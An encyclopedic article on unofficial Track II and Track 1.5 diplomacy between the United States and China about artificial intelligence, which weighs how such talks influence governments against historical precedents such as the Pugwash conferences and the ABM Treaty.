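# Unofficial diplomatic dialogue between states on artificial intelligence

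## What unofficial dialogue is and how it is meant to influence governments

In unofficial diplomatic dialogue, people from different states meet privately to discuss their governments' business without the power to commit those governments. Most participants are academics, scientists, company staff, and retired officials and military officers. Over the past seven years, some of these meetings have covered artificial intelligence (AI), and the best known have been between Americans and Chinese.

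One meeting with AI on its agenda took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The hosts were the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles the party's foreign relations, and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. The roughly 40 participants were Chinese officials from national departments and local governments, researchers from think tanks and universities, and Americans from business and strategic circles. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in a Chinese state-run newspaper, covers the host's speech at length but the participants' own discussion of AI in only half a sentence. It gives the theme, the headcount and the main speaker's name, but not whether anyone made a proposal about AI. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), from a regulatory news service, relies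 on the Chinese state broadcaster.

### The tracks and their names

Diplomats sort such contacts into numbered tracks. Track I means official talks between governments, whose representatives can commit their states. Track II means unofficial talks between people from different states who hold no government office or mandate. Track 1.5 mixes non-officials with serving officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. The Beijing meeting was Track 1.5. The tracks differ in their participants' authority. A former defence secretary in Track II talks may know far more than the junior official now responsible for the issue, but only the serving official can agree to anything on the government's behalf.

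The word "unofficial" describes the Chinese side less accurately. Party committees oversee China's universities and large think tanks, and a party department hosted the dialogue in Beijing. An American who hears a Chinese professor speak at a dialogue has some reason to think that the remarks stay close to the government's position and that the professor will report back.

The terms Track One and Track Two come from Joseph Montville, an American diplomat. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, an essay from the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa, dates them to 1980 and plays down their significance, explaining that Montville called official diplomacy Track One, so everything else became Track Two. The term Track Two appeared in print in Davidson and Montville's *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), a magazine article about how Americans and Russians could talk constructively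 on subjects including strategic arms limitation and covert action. Esalen's *Track Two* says the term was coined at the Soviet-American gatherings that the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre in California, organised during the Cold War. These accounts are consistent if Montville used the phrase in conversation for a year or so before publishing it.

Montville's idea of Track Two diplomacy was narrower than what the term now covers. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, quotes the 1981 definition: "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations". Montville was still writing about adversaries in political conflicts in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006). The model was a workshop for enemies, run by a facilitator who, as CIPS explains, offered no solutions and helped the parties build their own from a joint analysis. Dialogues on AI look more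 like policy seminars. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from September 2026, the aim today is to build understanding and work towards recommendations that both sides can accept.

### Organisers, money, guests and rules

Think tanks and universities usually convene the talks in pairs, one institution from each country. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. For its eighth round, former officials and experts from academia, think tanks and industry met off the record in Beijing for four days. That round led to the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*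 (2025).

When foundations rather than governments pay for an unofficial dialogue, a government can more easily say afterwards that it was not involved. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government does, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, found that the dialogues between China and the West mainly involved foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Xu (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, made the same observation and called it a weakness, arguing that scientists and engineers can turn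 a political negotiation into a technical problem that people can work on. The argument is sound but incomplete. A retired general can explain how the Pentagon would receive a proposal but probably cannot say whether a given test would catch a dangerous model. However, scientists often do not know whom to contact in government, and company staff know secrets that their employers and governments do not want them to share.

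Organisers often choose a neutral place such as Geneva, where participants don't need a visa from the rival state and neither government can easily watch them. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions espionage against participants as a risk of attending. It also records a complaint among American policymakers that Washington has to make concessions just to get China to talk. A trip to Switzerland looks less like a concession than a trip to Beijing. A body from a third country can also co-host. The Swiss-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held four rounds of Chinese-European talks on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's interim report, *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026). Many organisers don't use neutral ground, however. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns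 Hopkins University and New America, told KPBS of several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone.

Confidentiality rules also limit what participants can repeat. Under the Chatham House Rule, they may use what was said but may not reveal who said it. An American scholar can tell a contact at the State Department that a well-placed Chinese participant would accept limits on some use of AI. The scholar can even publish this, as long as nobody can work out who the speaker was. "Off the record", the National Committee's phrase, usually goes further and rules out public use of the remarks. Sacks says that people speak more candidly in these settings and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. The drawback is that participants can't pass on who made a remark, which is the most useful thing to know about it.

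### Four ways a private talk could change policy

Ryan Hass, a former American official who directs the China centre at Brookings, reports hearing scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another former official and a participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, answered in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders to explore the issues first. This explains why a government might listen, but not what listening could change. There are four separate mechanisms by which it could have an effect, and they would leave very different evidence.

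Unofficial dialogue can help governments find out where they use the same terms differently. *The State of AI Safety in China* points out that the Chinese expression 人工智能安全 covers both AI "safety" (protection against accidents and misuse) and AI "security" (protection of AI systems against attack). Two delegations can therefore agree that the subject is urgent while one is thinking of a model that escapes human control and the other of a data breach. In a dialogue, each side writes down what it means, the participants identify where the meanings differ, and they take the result home to the people who draft official texts. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warned in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that an agreement carries little weight if the two countries define its terms differently. Kimmel added that a phrase like "secure and controllable" can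 refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreigners.

This mechanism should be the easiest to trace, because a published list of definitions would be followed by an official document that uses one of them. A match is little evidence of influence unless the wording is unusual enough that two sets of government drafters would be unlikely to choose it independently.

Unofficial dialogue is meant to correct governments' beliefs about the other side. Suppose an American participant arrives convinced that Chinese concern about AI accidents is insincere. Over several meetings, this person hears how Chinese colleagues reason, watches them react in a simulated crisis, and revises that belief in one direction or the other. The participant then briefs officials, who adjust their forecasts of what Beijing would do. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International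 Studies, a Washington think tank, told KPBS that such dialogue produces a sort of road map of the other side's views and likely reactions. An article in China-US Focus rates simulations as an especially valuable part of past expert exchanges on military AI, ahead of work on terminology and case studies.

The hope is usually that correcting misperceptions will reassure participants. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told the same reporters that Chinese participants now say AI is too important to leave undiscussed, even though China has not reached parity. Sacks hears "a sense of shared vulnerability". Both are probably reporting accurately what they heard, but the Chinese experts who come to these meetings are those who want to talk and are allowed to. Their mood may be a poor guide to that of the officials who fund laboratories or plan for war. Better-informed participants might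 also come home more worried.

Changes in belief are hard to detect. Possible signs include a shift in a participant's articles or testimony after a round of talks, or an intelligence assessment that starts to describe the other country differently. Interviewing participants before and after each meeting would provide better evidence, but organisers who have promised discretion have little reason to do so.

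Unofficial dialogue lets governments test proposals they can later disown, which Edelman calls "total deniability". Someone at a Track II meeting suggests an idea that no official could safely raise. If the other side rejects the idea, the government can disown it because the speaker didn't represent anyone. If the other side shows interest, a participant tells an official at home, who can raise it through formal channels with much less risk of a public refusal.

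China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was then the senior China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level at which the talks might resume and the topics they might cover, and then "took it back into the formal channels". At their 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the talks.

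In this account, though, the ideas began in the government. Officials who already knew what they wanted used the unofficial meetings to test their ideas, which is useful but different from experts supplying a policy that officials lacked. Evidence of influence would be a proposal that appears first in an unofficial setting and later in an official one, with a known person who was present at both or spoke to both. Determining whether the idea came from the meetings or was only tested there also requires knowing who wrote the proposal down first.

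Unofficial dialogues can continue when official channels between Washington and Beijing close, because no government has to be seen agreeing to them. Kimmel lists the suspensions of 2022, which covered law enforcement and climate talks as well as military ones. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Participants in a CISS podcast discuss the practical value of unofficial exchanges, and the podcast's introduction suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk.

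Meeting dates show whether a dialogue survived a freeze, but it is harder to tell whether its survival did any good, because the benefit would consist largely of misunderstandings that never occurred. Kennedy claims only that Track IIs can "buy time" and prepare the ground, and adds that they need some support from both governments and do not fill a vacuum of leadership. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the dialogues less than its predecessors did. If so, all four mechanisms suffer, since each needs an official who is willing to listen.

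### Trust and predictability

Organisers say that dialogue builds trust, but "trust" can mean several things. When Beran says that both sides need confidence that the meeting is "a safe space", he means trust that the other participants speak sincerely and will keep what they hear confidential. Repeated meetings can plausibly build this kind of trust.

Trust in another government is the belief that it will keep a promise even when it would benefit from breaking it. Friendship between two professors is poor evidence for that belief. In 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed not to hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or to knowingly support such theft. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

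A state can predict fairly well what a rival will do, and know which of its own actions would alarm that rival, without believing what the rival says about its motives. A road map of the kind Kennedy describes adds to this predictability. So do confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as notifying the other side of an incident, that make intentions clearer without limiting weapons or technology. According to CISS, the Chinese-European talks aimed to identify such measures for military AI.

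The two sides of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue differ on how much trust official agreement requires. Edelman told the Brookings podcast that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues and that the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart, argued in a September 2026 essay for CISS that the main obstacles are more political than technical and that meaningful official progress probably depends on a minimum of mutual trust. In practice, Xiao wrote, this would mean avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. That condition would constrain Washington more than Beijing, and an American official might well read it as a bargaining position. The two views are partly compatible. Shared interest can bring rivals into talks, and predictability may be enough for an arrangement that each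 side can check, but a promise that nobody can check requires trust in the other government, which even a well-run seminar cannot supply.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Transfer is the movement of an idea, term or proposal from an unofficial dialogue into government policy or official talks. Establishing it requires showing that the idea came up in the dialogue, that someone took it to an official, and that the government would have acted differently without it. Because the dialogues are confidential, outsiders cannot see what participants said and usually cannot find out whom they told afterwards.

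Those who do speak have reasons to say that the dialogue worked. Organisers need donors, and participants want to believe that the meetings were useful. Shanahan told KPBS that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". KPBS's report gives no other evidence for this. Shanahan may be right, but it is not obvious that either government needed the dialogue to conclude that a person should make that decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments reached this view independently or learned it from the same experts.

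Beran's testimony about the military talks is better evidence than this, because Beran worked in the White House, which received the answers from the unofficial meetings. But Beran is now the incoming president of the National Committee, which runs Track II dialogues. The Biden administration had also wanted to resume the military talks since the day China stopped them, so the unofficial soundings may have determined how the talks resumed while having little effect on whether they did.

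Governments have a reason to stay quiet or deny everything, because being able to do so is what made the channel valuable. The best evidence of influence would come from documents not written for publication, such as a memo that cites a meeting or a draft with its source noted in the margin. Some of that material from the Cold War dialogues, such as the Pugwash conferences of Western and Soviet scientists, took decades to surface, and the AI dialogues are too recent for similar documents to have emerged.

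A lack of visible results does not settle whether dialogue influences governments either. Hass says that progress in seven years of meetings with the Chinese side has been "very jagged", with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden steps forward. Supporters can therefore explain away any number of empty meetings, so a claim of influence needs to be tied to a specific text or decision. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) bases its recommendations to organisers on comparable past events, the Track II literature and the writers' own experience. This is a sensible way to plan a meeting, but it cannot show how the meeting will affect a government.

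### How many dialogues there are

The number of dialogues is uncertain, but *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues focused on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two concentrated on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The report put the number of dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone at more than 40.

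In September 2026 Kimmel credited Concordia AI with a count of 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. Concordia AI had released a new edition of its report that July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, but Kimmel does not say whether the figure comes from that edition or what it includes. The 2024 count covers both Track 1.5 and Track II. Kimmel mentions only Track II, and gives the number while describing talks about AI safety risks since the US and Chinese governments last met on the subject, in May 2024. If the 12 are all the dialogues about AI, the total has grown by half in two years. If they are only the ones about safety, the comparable 2024 figure is two, and the number has grown sixfold. Neither year's count distinguishes dialogues that meet every year from those that met once and lapsed.

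## How earlier unofficial dialogues fared: nuclear arms, the Middle East and military hotlines

Supporters of unofficial dialogue on AI often cite a Cold War precedent. American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons for years at the Pugwash Conferences, and in 1972 their governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Historians can now read some of what Soviet leaders said in private about the scientists' main argument. The leaders certainly knew the argument, but it is much less clear whether it changed their decision.

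### An argument against missile defence

The first Pugwash conference took place in 1957, inspired by a manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the conference. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss security policy at the time, according to Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), a case study written for funders of such dialogues.

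The Americans came to believe that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming nuclear missiles, would make both countries less safe. If the Soviet Union built enough interceptors to stop 500 American warheads, the United States would add 500 warheads to keep its ability to retaliate. The arsenals would have grown and the Soviet Union would be no better protected. It would also have spent more than its rival if a warhead cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it. The scientists also worried that in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first, because defences would cope better with the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack than with its full force.

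American experts developed their doubts about nuclear defence at home. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, quotes Jerome Wiesner, who had directed the staff of a government study of the subject. The study convinced him that nobody could feasibly protect the American people in a global nuclear war. Martin finds no evidence that the Pugwash meetings generated new policy ideas. The Americans used them to try to persuade other participants.

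According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists proposed a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to Soviet colleagues in 1964, eight years before the governments signed one. The proposal met resistance. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical that January and more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him before and after this change credited it to the informal meetings in between. Martin thinks Americans could use these conversations to explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, whereas American journals discussed ABMs in terms of American interests. The smaller meetings that grew out of the large annual conferences, such as those of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, were probably more important for this than the conferences themselves.

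### Kosygin's objections

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the United States was deciding whether to build its own. Harlan Cleveland briefed America's NATO allies that March in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council* (1967). American planners had studied systems costing from $4 billion to $40 billion and were virtually certain that the Soviet Union would respond to one, perhaps with more missiles or with devices to get past the defence. But the US government had accepted only half of the scientists' case, and Cleveland told the allies that defences on both sides should not tempt either to strike first.

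In the secret briefing, Cleveland said that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the Western arguments at Pugwash and similar forums for some years, and had understood them well enough to publish rebuttals. This is unusually good evidence that an idea passed through an unofficial dialogue. It is also evidence that the idea had not persuaded the Soviet government three years after the 1964 conversations.

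Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had explained why in London a few weeks earlier. He told British ministers that he "fully understood" that one side's defences stimulated the other to develop new offensive weapons, according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), an American official's notes on the British record. But he called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper, and said mankind could live in peace if all countries perfected their defences.

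That June, President Lyndon Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, make the case in person over lunch. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the talk. Kosygin had heard the argument before, however. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the Glassboro discussions, reports that he was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

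Although Kosygin refused, he said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara and Johnson both replied that they were proposing this. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin still objected two days later that the proposals covered only defensive systems. The most senior official channel available had therefore failed to convey even the scope of the American offer. Kosygin also saw little prospect for disarmament talks while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

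In August, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, offered a partial explanation over lunch in Moscow. His American companion reported it to the secretary of state in a letter of 4 August 1967, published by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin said that opponents of an agreement could raise all kinds of technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The American took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and gathered that the government had debated the matter at length. A physicist could dispute such arguments, which is a good reason to think that the Soviet scientists were useful in Moscow. But Dobrynin added that McNamara had been much more convincing when the two of them spoke privately, so an American official could evidently make the case well too, in private.

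### The case for influence

The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two places each, the capital and one launch site for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet government had called missile defence humane five years earlier, but it now agreed to give up nearly all of it. In 1974 the two countries cut the limit to one place each, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

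Adler attributes the treaty to an American epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and can bring them into policy. These experts developed a theory of arms control, which the American government chose as the basis for negotiation and which then spread to the Soviet Union. The process resembles evolution in that governments select and retain a few of many competing ideas. Adler is arguing against the school of international relations that explains cooperation by the distribution of power. He argues that, without the experts, it is hard to explain why the superpowers came to think of cooperation as arms control.

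In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives more weight than Adler does to contacts across borders. He argues that American scientists persuaded influential Soviet scientists at Pugwash and related meetings, and that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. The difference affects what the case shows about Track II. If Adler's experts had convinced only Washington, American negotiators would still have taken the theory to Moscow, and the unofficial meetings might have added little. Pugwash is a success for unofficial dialogue only if Soviet scientists did something that American officials could not have done.

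The American side is well documented. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Wiesner and three other members of the first President's Science Advisory Committee among those who discussed ABMs with Johnson, McNamara and the military chiefs. No comparable list exists for the Soviet side. Von Hippel names two senior scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who helped persuade the Soviet government. Martin reviews Evangelista's evidence piece by piece and reports that Soviet participants had personal and institutional ties to the top leadership, but that very little evidence survives that they appealed to it directly.

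Other evidence also suggests that the Soviet government was watching. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on anti-ballistic missiles and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Disarmament Study Group that December. One of the Soviet participants in Pugwash was a KGB agent, who could have reported directly to the leadership. Surveillance limited the Soviet scientists' freedom, but it may also have brought their discussions to more readers.

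### Cost, technology and parity

The rival explanation is that the Soviet government would have signed anyway. ABMs were expensive, and Kosygin said in London that this was why he did not want to develop them. Cleveland estimated that a full-scale Soviet system would cost $20 billion or more, but pointed out that the cost had not stopped the Soviet Union from starting one.

The technology was also disappointing. Martin thinks that by 1972 failed projects and internal assessments had made the Soviet government fairly pessimistic about missile defence in the near term. It would therefore have had little to lose by agreeing not to build interceptors. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, also wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States.

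Parity probably mattered too. A country with fewer offensive missiles has good reason to refuse limits that might lock in its inferiority. The American who lunched with Dobrynin insisted that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage. By late 1969, when formal arms talks opened, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States, so an agreement covering both kinds of weapon seemed much less likely to leave it at a disadvantage.

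Soviet negotiators eventually used the American scientists' reasoning, in public and in private. They may have believed it, or it may have been a convenient way to tell the Americans they were ready for a deal. Martin considers it about as likely that the technical advisers had all lost faith in ABMs, in which case the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway, as that enough optimism remained for the scientists' concerns to be decisive. Martin still calls the case a "big win" for Track II. A reader objected, with some justification, that this fits poorly with even odds. Replying to another reader, Martin wrote that Pugwash was not necessary for the treaty but very probably contributed significantly to it.

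The timing favours the sceptics somewhat. In February 1967 Kosygin could state the argument accurately, but he still rejected it. Over the next five years the argument did not get any stronger, while the Soviet missile force grew and the ABM programme ran into trouble. However, leaders who already have reasons to change a policy still need someone to tell them that the change is sound, and Dobrynin's remark suggests that Soviet diplomats could not do this against their own generals. The scientists could have decided a debate inside the government that was already moving their way. Even so, the treaty achieved less than its fame suggests. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and Martin doubts that the treaty did much directly to slow the arms race, crediting it mainly with better relations and later agreements.

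Historians can establish from Soviet archives who met whom and when Soviet leaders knew the argument. To learn why Brezhnev agreed to the treaty, they would also need a record of what his advisers told him and what he made of it, and Soviet secrecy has left very little of that. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista describes working in Moscow in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. One particularly valuable find was a report on fifteen years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, drafted in September 1972. He wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to claim credit for the treaty signed that May. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a researcher's interview notes, records that Evangelista had found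 less in the Soviet archives than one might hope.

### The Middle East and South Asia

People study Pugwash because a treaty followed, which also makes it an odd case to generalise from. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, covers dialogues on regional security whether or not they succeeded. It compares the Middle East with South Asia and assesses how far the dialogues in each region had progressed through three stages. In "socialization", a small group of influential people, including military officers, learns to think differently about security. In "filtering", the ideas spread to parliaments, the media and the public. In the last stage, governments change their policies.

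Kaye estimates that about 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in around 100 Middle Eastern dialogue events during the 1990s. Many learned the vocabulary of arms control. Senior Iranian advisers and Egyptian officials later used the dialogues' language in speeches, and ideas from the dialogues influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. But the second stage mostly failed, and Kaye found no extensive shift in security policy in either region.

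Some of the reasons lay with the participants. Some might reject cooperation from the start, and others came away with a worse opinion of their adversary. Those who did change their minds often had little influence over officials, and South Asia had no established way to pass ideas to governments beyond informal contacts. Domestic politics made even well-connected participants cautious. In much of the Middle East, open support for cooperation with Israel was dangerous, and Israelis suspected that cooperative positions would signal weakness. Governments with little legitimacy could not risk giving their opponents such an issue, especially if the idea seemed to come from the West. Participants therefore kept quiet about the meetings, which protected them but also kept the ideas from spreading.

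Regional conflict made these problems worse. Dialogues did best when official peace talks were already progressing, so unofficial channels were hardest to use when they were most needed. This is a reason to doubt that Track II can replace Track I during a freeze. The meetings may continue, but officials are less likely to act on their results.

South Asian dialogues got further. India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile tests and military exercises, and Kaye reports that participants in Track II dialogues had discussed these confidence-building measures first. A proposed gas pipeline from Iran to India and Pakistan also moved from an unofficial group to official talks. One Pakistani general who took part in several dialogues later became ambassador to Washington, which supports Kaye's advice to invite a wide range of people, even hostile ones, in case they later hold office.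 This order of events suggests that the dialogues helped, but it does not show that they were needed. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches, and Indian and Pakistani officials could have copied that agreement without the dialogues.

### Attempts to measure the effect

Systematic evaluation has not progressed much since Kaye's study. *Toward a Normative Turn in Track Two Diplomacy?* (Palmiano Federer, 2021) describes exponential growth in scholarship over almost six decades. But in the same year, Jones (2021) wrote in *Best Practices in Track Two Diplomacy* that important gaps remained, partly because the dialogues are often confidential, and CIPS called on practitioners to examine more systematically what their meetings achieve.

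Martin cites one statistical analysis that associates Track II with a better chance of an "effective outcome" in negotiations. Stephen Clare, who found the analysis while reviewing the evidence for the charity Founders Pledge, gave it little weight because it was not an experiment, no other analysis supported it and it may not have measured the right thing. A more basic problem is that organisers hold dialogues where they think progress is possible, and governments let people attend when relations allow it, so an agreement that follows a dialogue may have had the same causes as the dialogue. Researchers cannot rule this out with an experiment because they cannot randomly assign rival states to hold talks.

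Dialogues are also hard to compare because the word "dialogue" covers so much. The United States Institute of Peace's *Track 2 Dialogues Evidence Review Paper* cites a South African survey of methods for groups ranging from 20 people to several thousand. An average effect across all of these would do little to help anyone plan a meeting of two dozen AI experts.

Researchers have mostly resorted to comparing cases. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton student workshop's report on the Middle East, distinguishes places where Track II could support official talks, such as Iran, from those where it had limited influence, such as Syria. It also includes a survey for evaluating dialogues. Inclusive Peace's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023) directly examines transfer in the Yemeni and Syrian wars, and describes both obstacles and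 cases where transfer worked.

A defender of Track II can reply that average results don't matter. If most dialogues achieve nothing and a few prevent disasters, those few determine whether Track II is worth funding, and Martin chose Pugwash for that reason. This is a reasonable way for a donor to think, but the case for funding then depends on whether the famous successes were real and how many dialogues failed for each one.

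### Restoring military contacts after 2022

In the NPR report that KPBS republished, Sarah Beran describes a more modest success, in which the Biden administration used Track II to sound out China about resuming military talks. The participants did not have to persuade anyone of a new theory. They had a question that officials wanted answered and a direct way to deliver the answer, which the participants Kaye describes often lacked.

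Beran's recollection does not identify the meetings, the terms suggested or the Chinese replies. A Chinese official's account of the same exchange would make it much stronger evidence. Official talks can also influence unofficial ones. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Beran told NPR that the National Committee was considering how to use whatever the two presidents said about AI as the starting point for its next Track II meeting.

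### How AI differs from missiles

In 1972 the two governments owned every missile that the treaty covered, so their leaders could carry out what they signed. Private companies develop much of the most capable AI, so a government that agreed to limit it would have to bind those companies by law or contract, and they could lobby against the agreement. But company staff who attend a dialogue can sometimes change how their employer tests or releases a model without waiting for a treaty, whereas Pugwash physicists had no equivalent power over missiles.

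Companies can also make proposals. In September 2026, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but KPBS reported that the idea was poorly received in China. When the side that is ahead proposes a halt, the side that is behind suspects an attempt to keep it behind, and Shanahan, the retired general, says that China sees itself as the underdog in AI. The Soviet Union accepted arms limits after it had caught up. If catching up was what made agreement possible, better conversations between experts may not be enough to produce an AI agreement while one side believes it is losing.

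AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. American scientists proposed an ABM treaty in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972. The weapons at issue were recognisably the same throughout. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a language model that struggled to keep a story coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Experts who took eight years to agree on the dangers of a particular AI system would finish long after people had stopped using it. They would do better to discuss things that outlast individual models, such as how to report an accident.

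Missile defences were large and fairly easy to find. Cleveland could tell NATO that the Soviet Union was deploying interceptors around Moscow and had paraded the missile in 1964. American analysts were less sure of the purpose of a second Soviet system, which they thought was probably for shooting down aircraft, but they could see where it was. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy, and its developers often learn what it can do only by testing it after training. Governments could count a rival's chips or data centres to estimate its computing power, but they would not learn from this whether one of its models could help someone build a biological weapon. To limit such a capability, experts from both countries would first have to agree on a test for it, and then find a way to run the test without giving the other side the model.

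## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and its two glossaries

American and Chinese participants began meeting in October 2019 to discuss military AI, in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Unlike the physicists at Pugwash, who disagreed about missile defence but all knew what an interceptor was, the participants used words such as "autonomous" and "control" in different ways, and it took them some time to find out how different. The dialogue has since published two glossaries, one written by each team. These let outsiders compare the teams' definitions, although the discussions themselves are private.

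### Origins and participants

In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Afterwards, Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, recounted this in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025). The Chinese team wanted to have a channel of communication and to avoid misunderstandings.

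Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue while at Brookings, explained the American motives in the same webinar. The AI program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. Meserole feared that each country would build up its forces because the other was doing so, until they stumbled into a war neither wanted. The Americans also believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and reached other countries later, and they hoped norms for AI would do the same.

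Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue with the Berggruen Institute, also takes part and gave closing remarks at the twelfth round. The teams meet in third countries, though they met online for a period during the pandemic. They held the ninth, twelfth and fourteenth rounds in Munich in February 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the thirteenth in Dubai in November 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still put the total at 14 rounds in June 2026.

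Each recent round has had 30 to 40 participants, or slightly more. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, leads the American delegation. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) also names Tucker Hamilton, former head of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. Most of the Chinese team are scholars of international relations, law or technology, and two are retired senior colonels. The team list in CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

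### Memos, scenarios and games

For the first few years the two teams published nothing about their meetings. Meserole thinks this reduced the pressure on participants, and that it helped that they had eaten dinner together before the pandemic forced them online. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other to read in advance. Meserole most valued the memos on how AI systems fail. If American planners think that the Chinese don't know how unreliable a system is, they will expect China to deploy it early, and will be tempted to skip their own safety checks to keep up. A competent Chinese memo on the subject removes that reason to rush, but it cannot show that the Chinese military acts on what the scholars know. Meserole did not name any decision that the memos changed.

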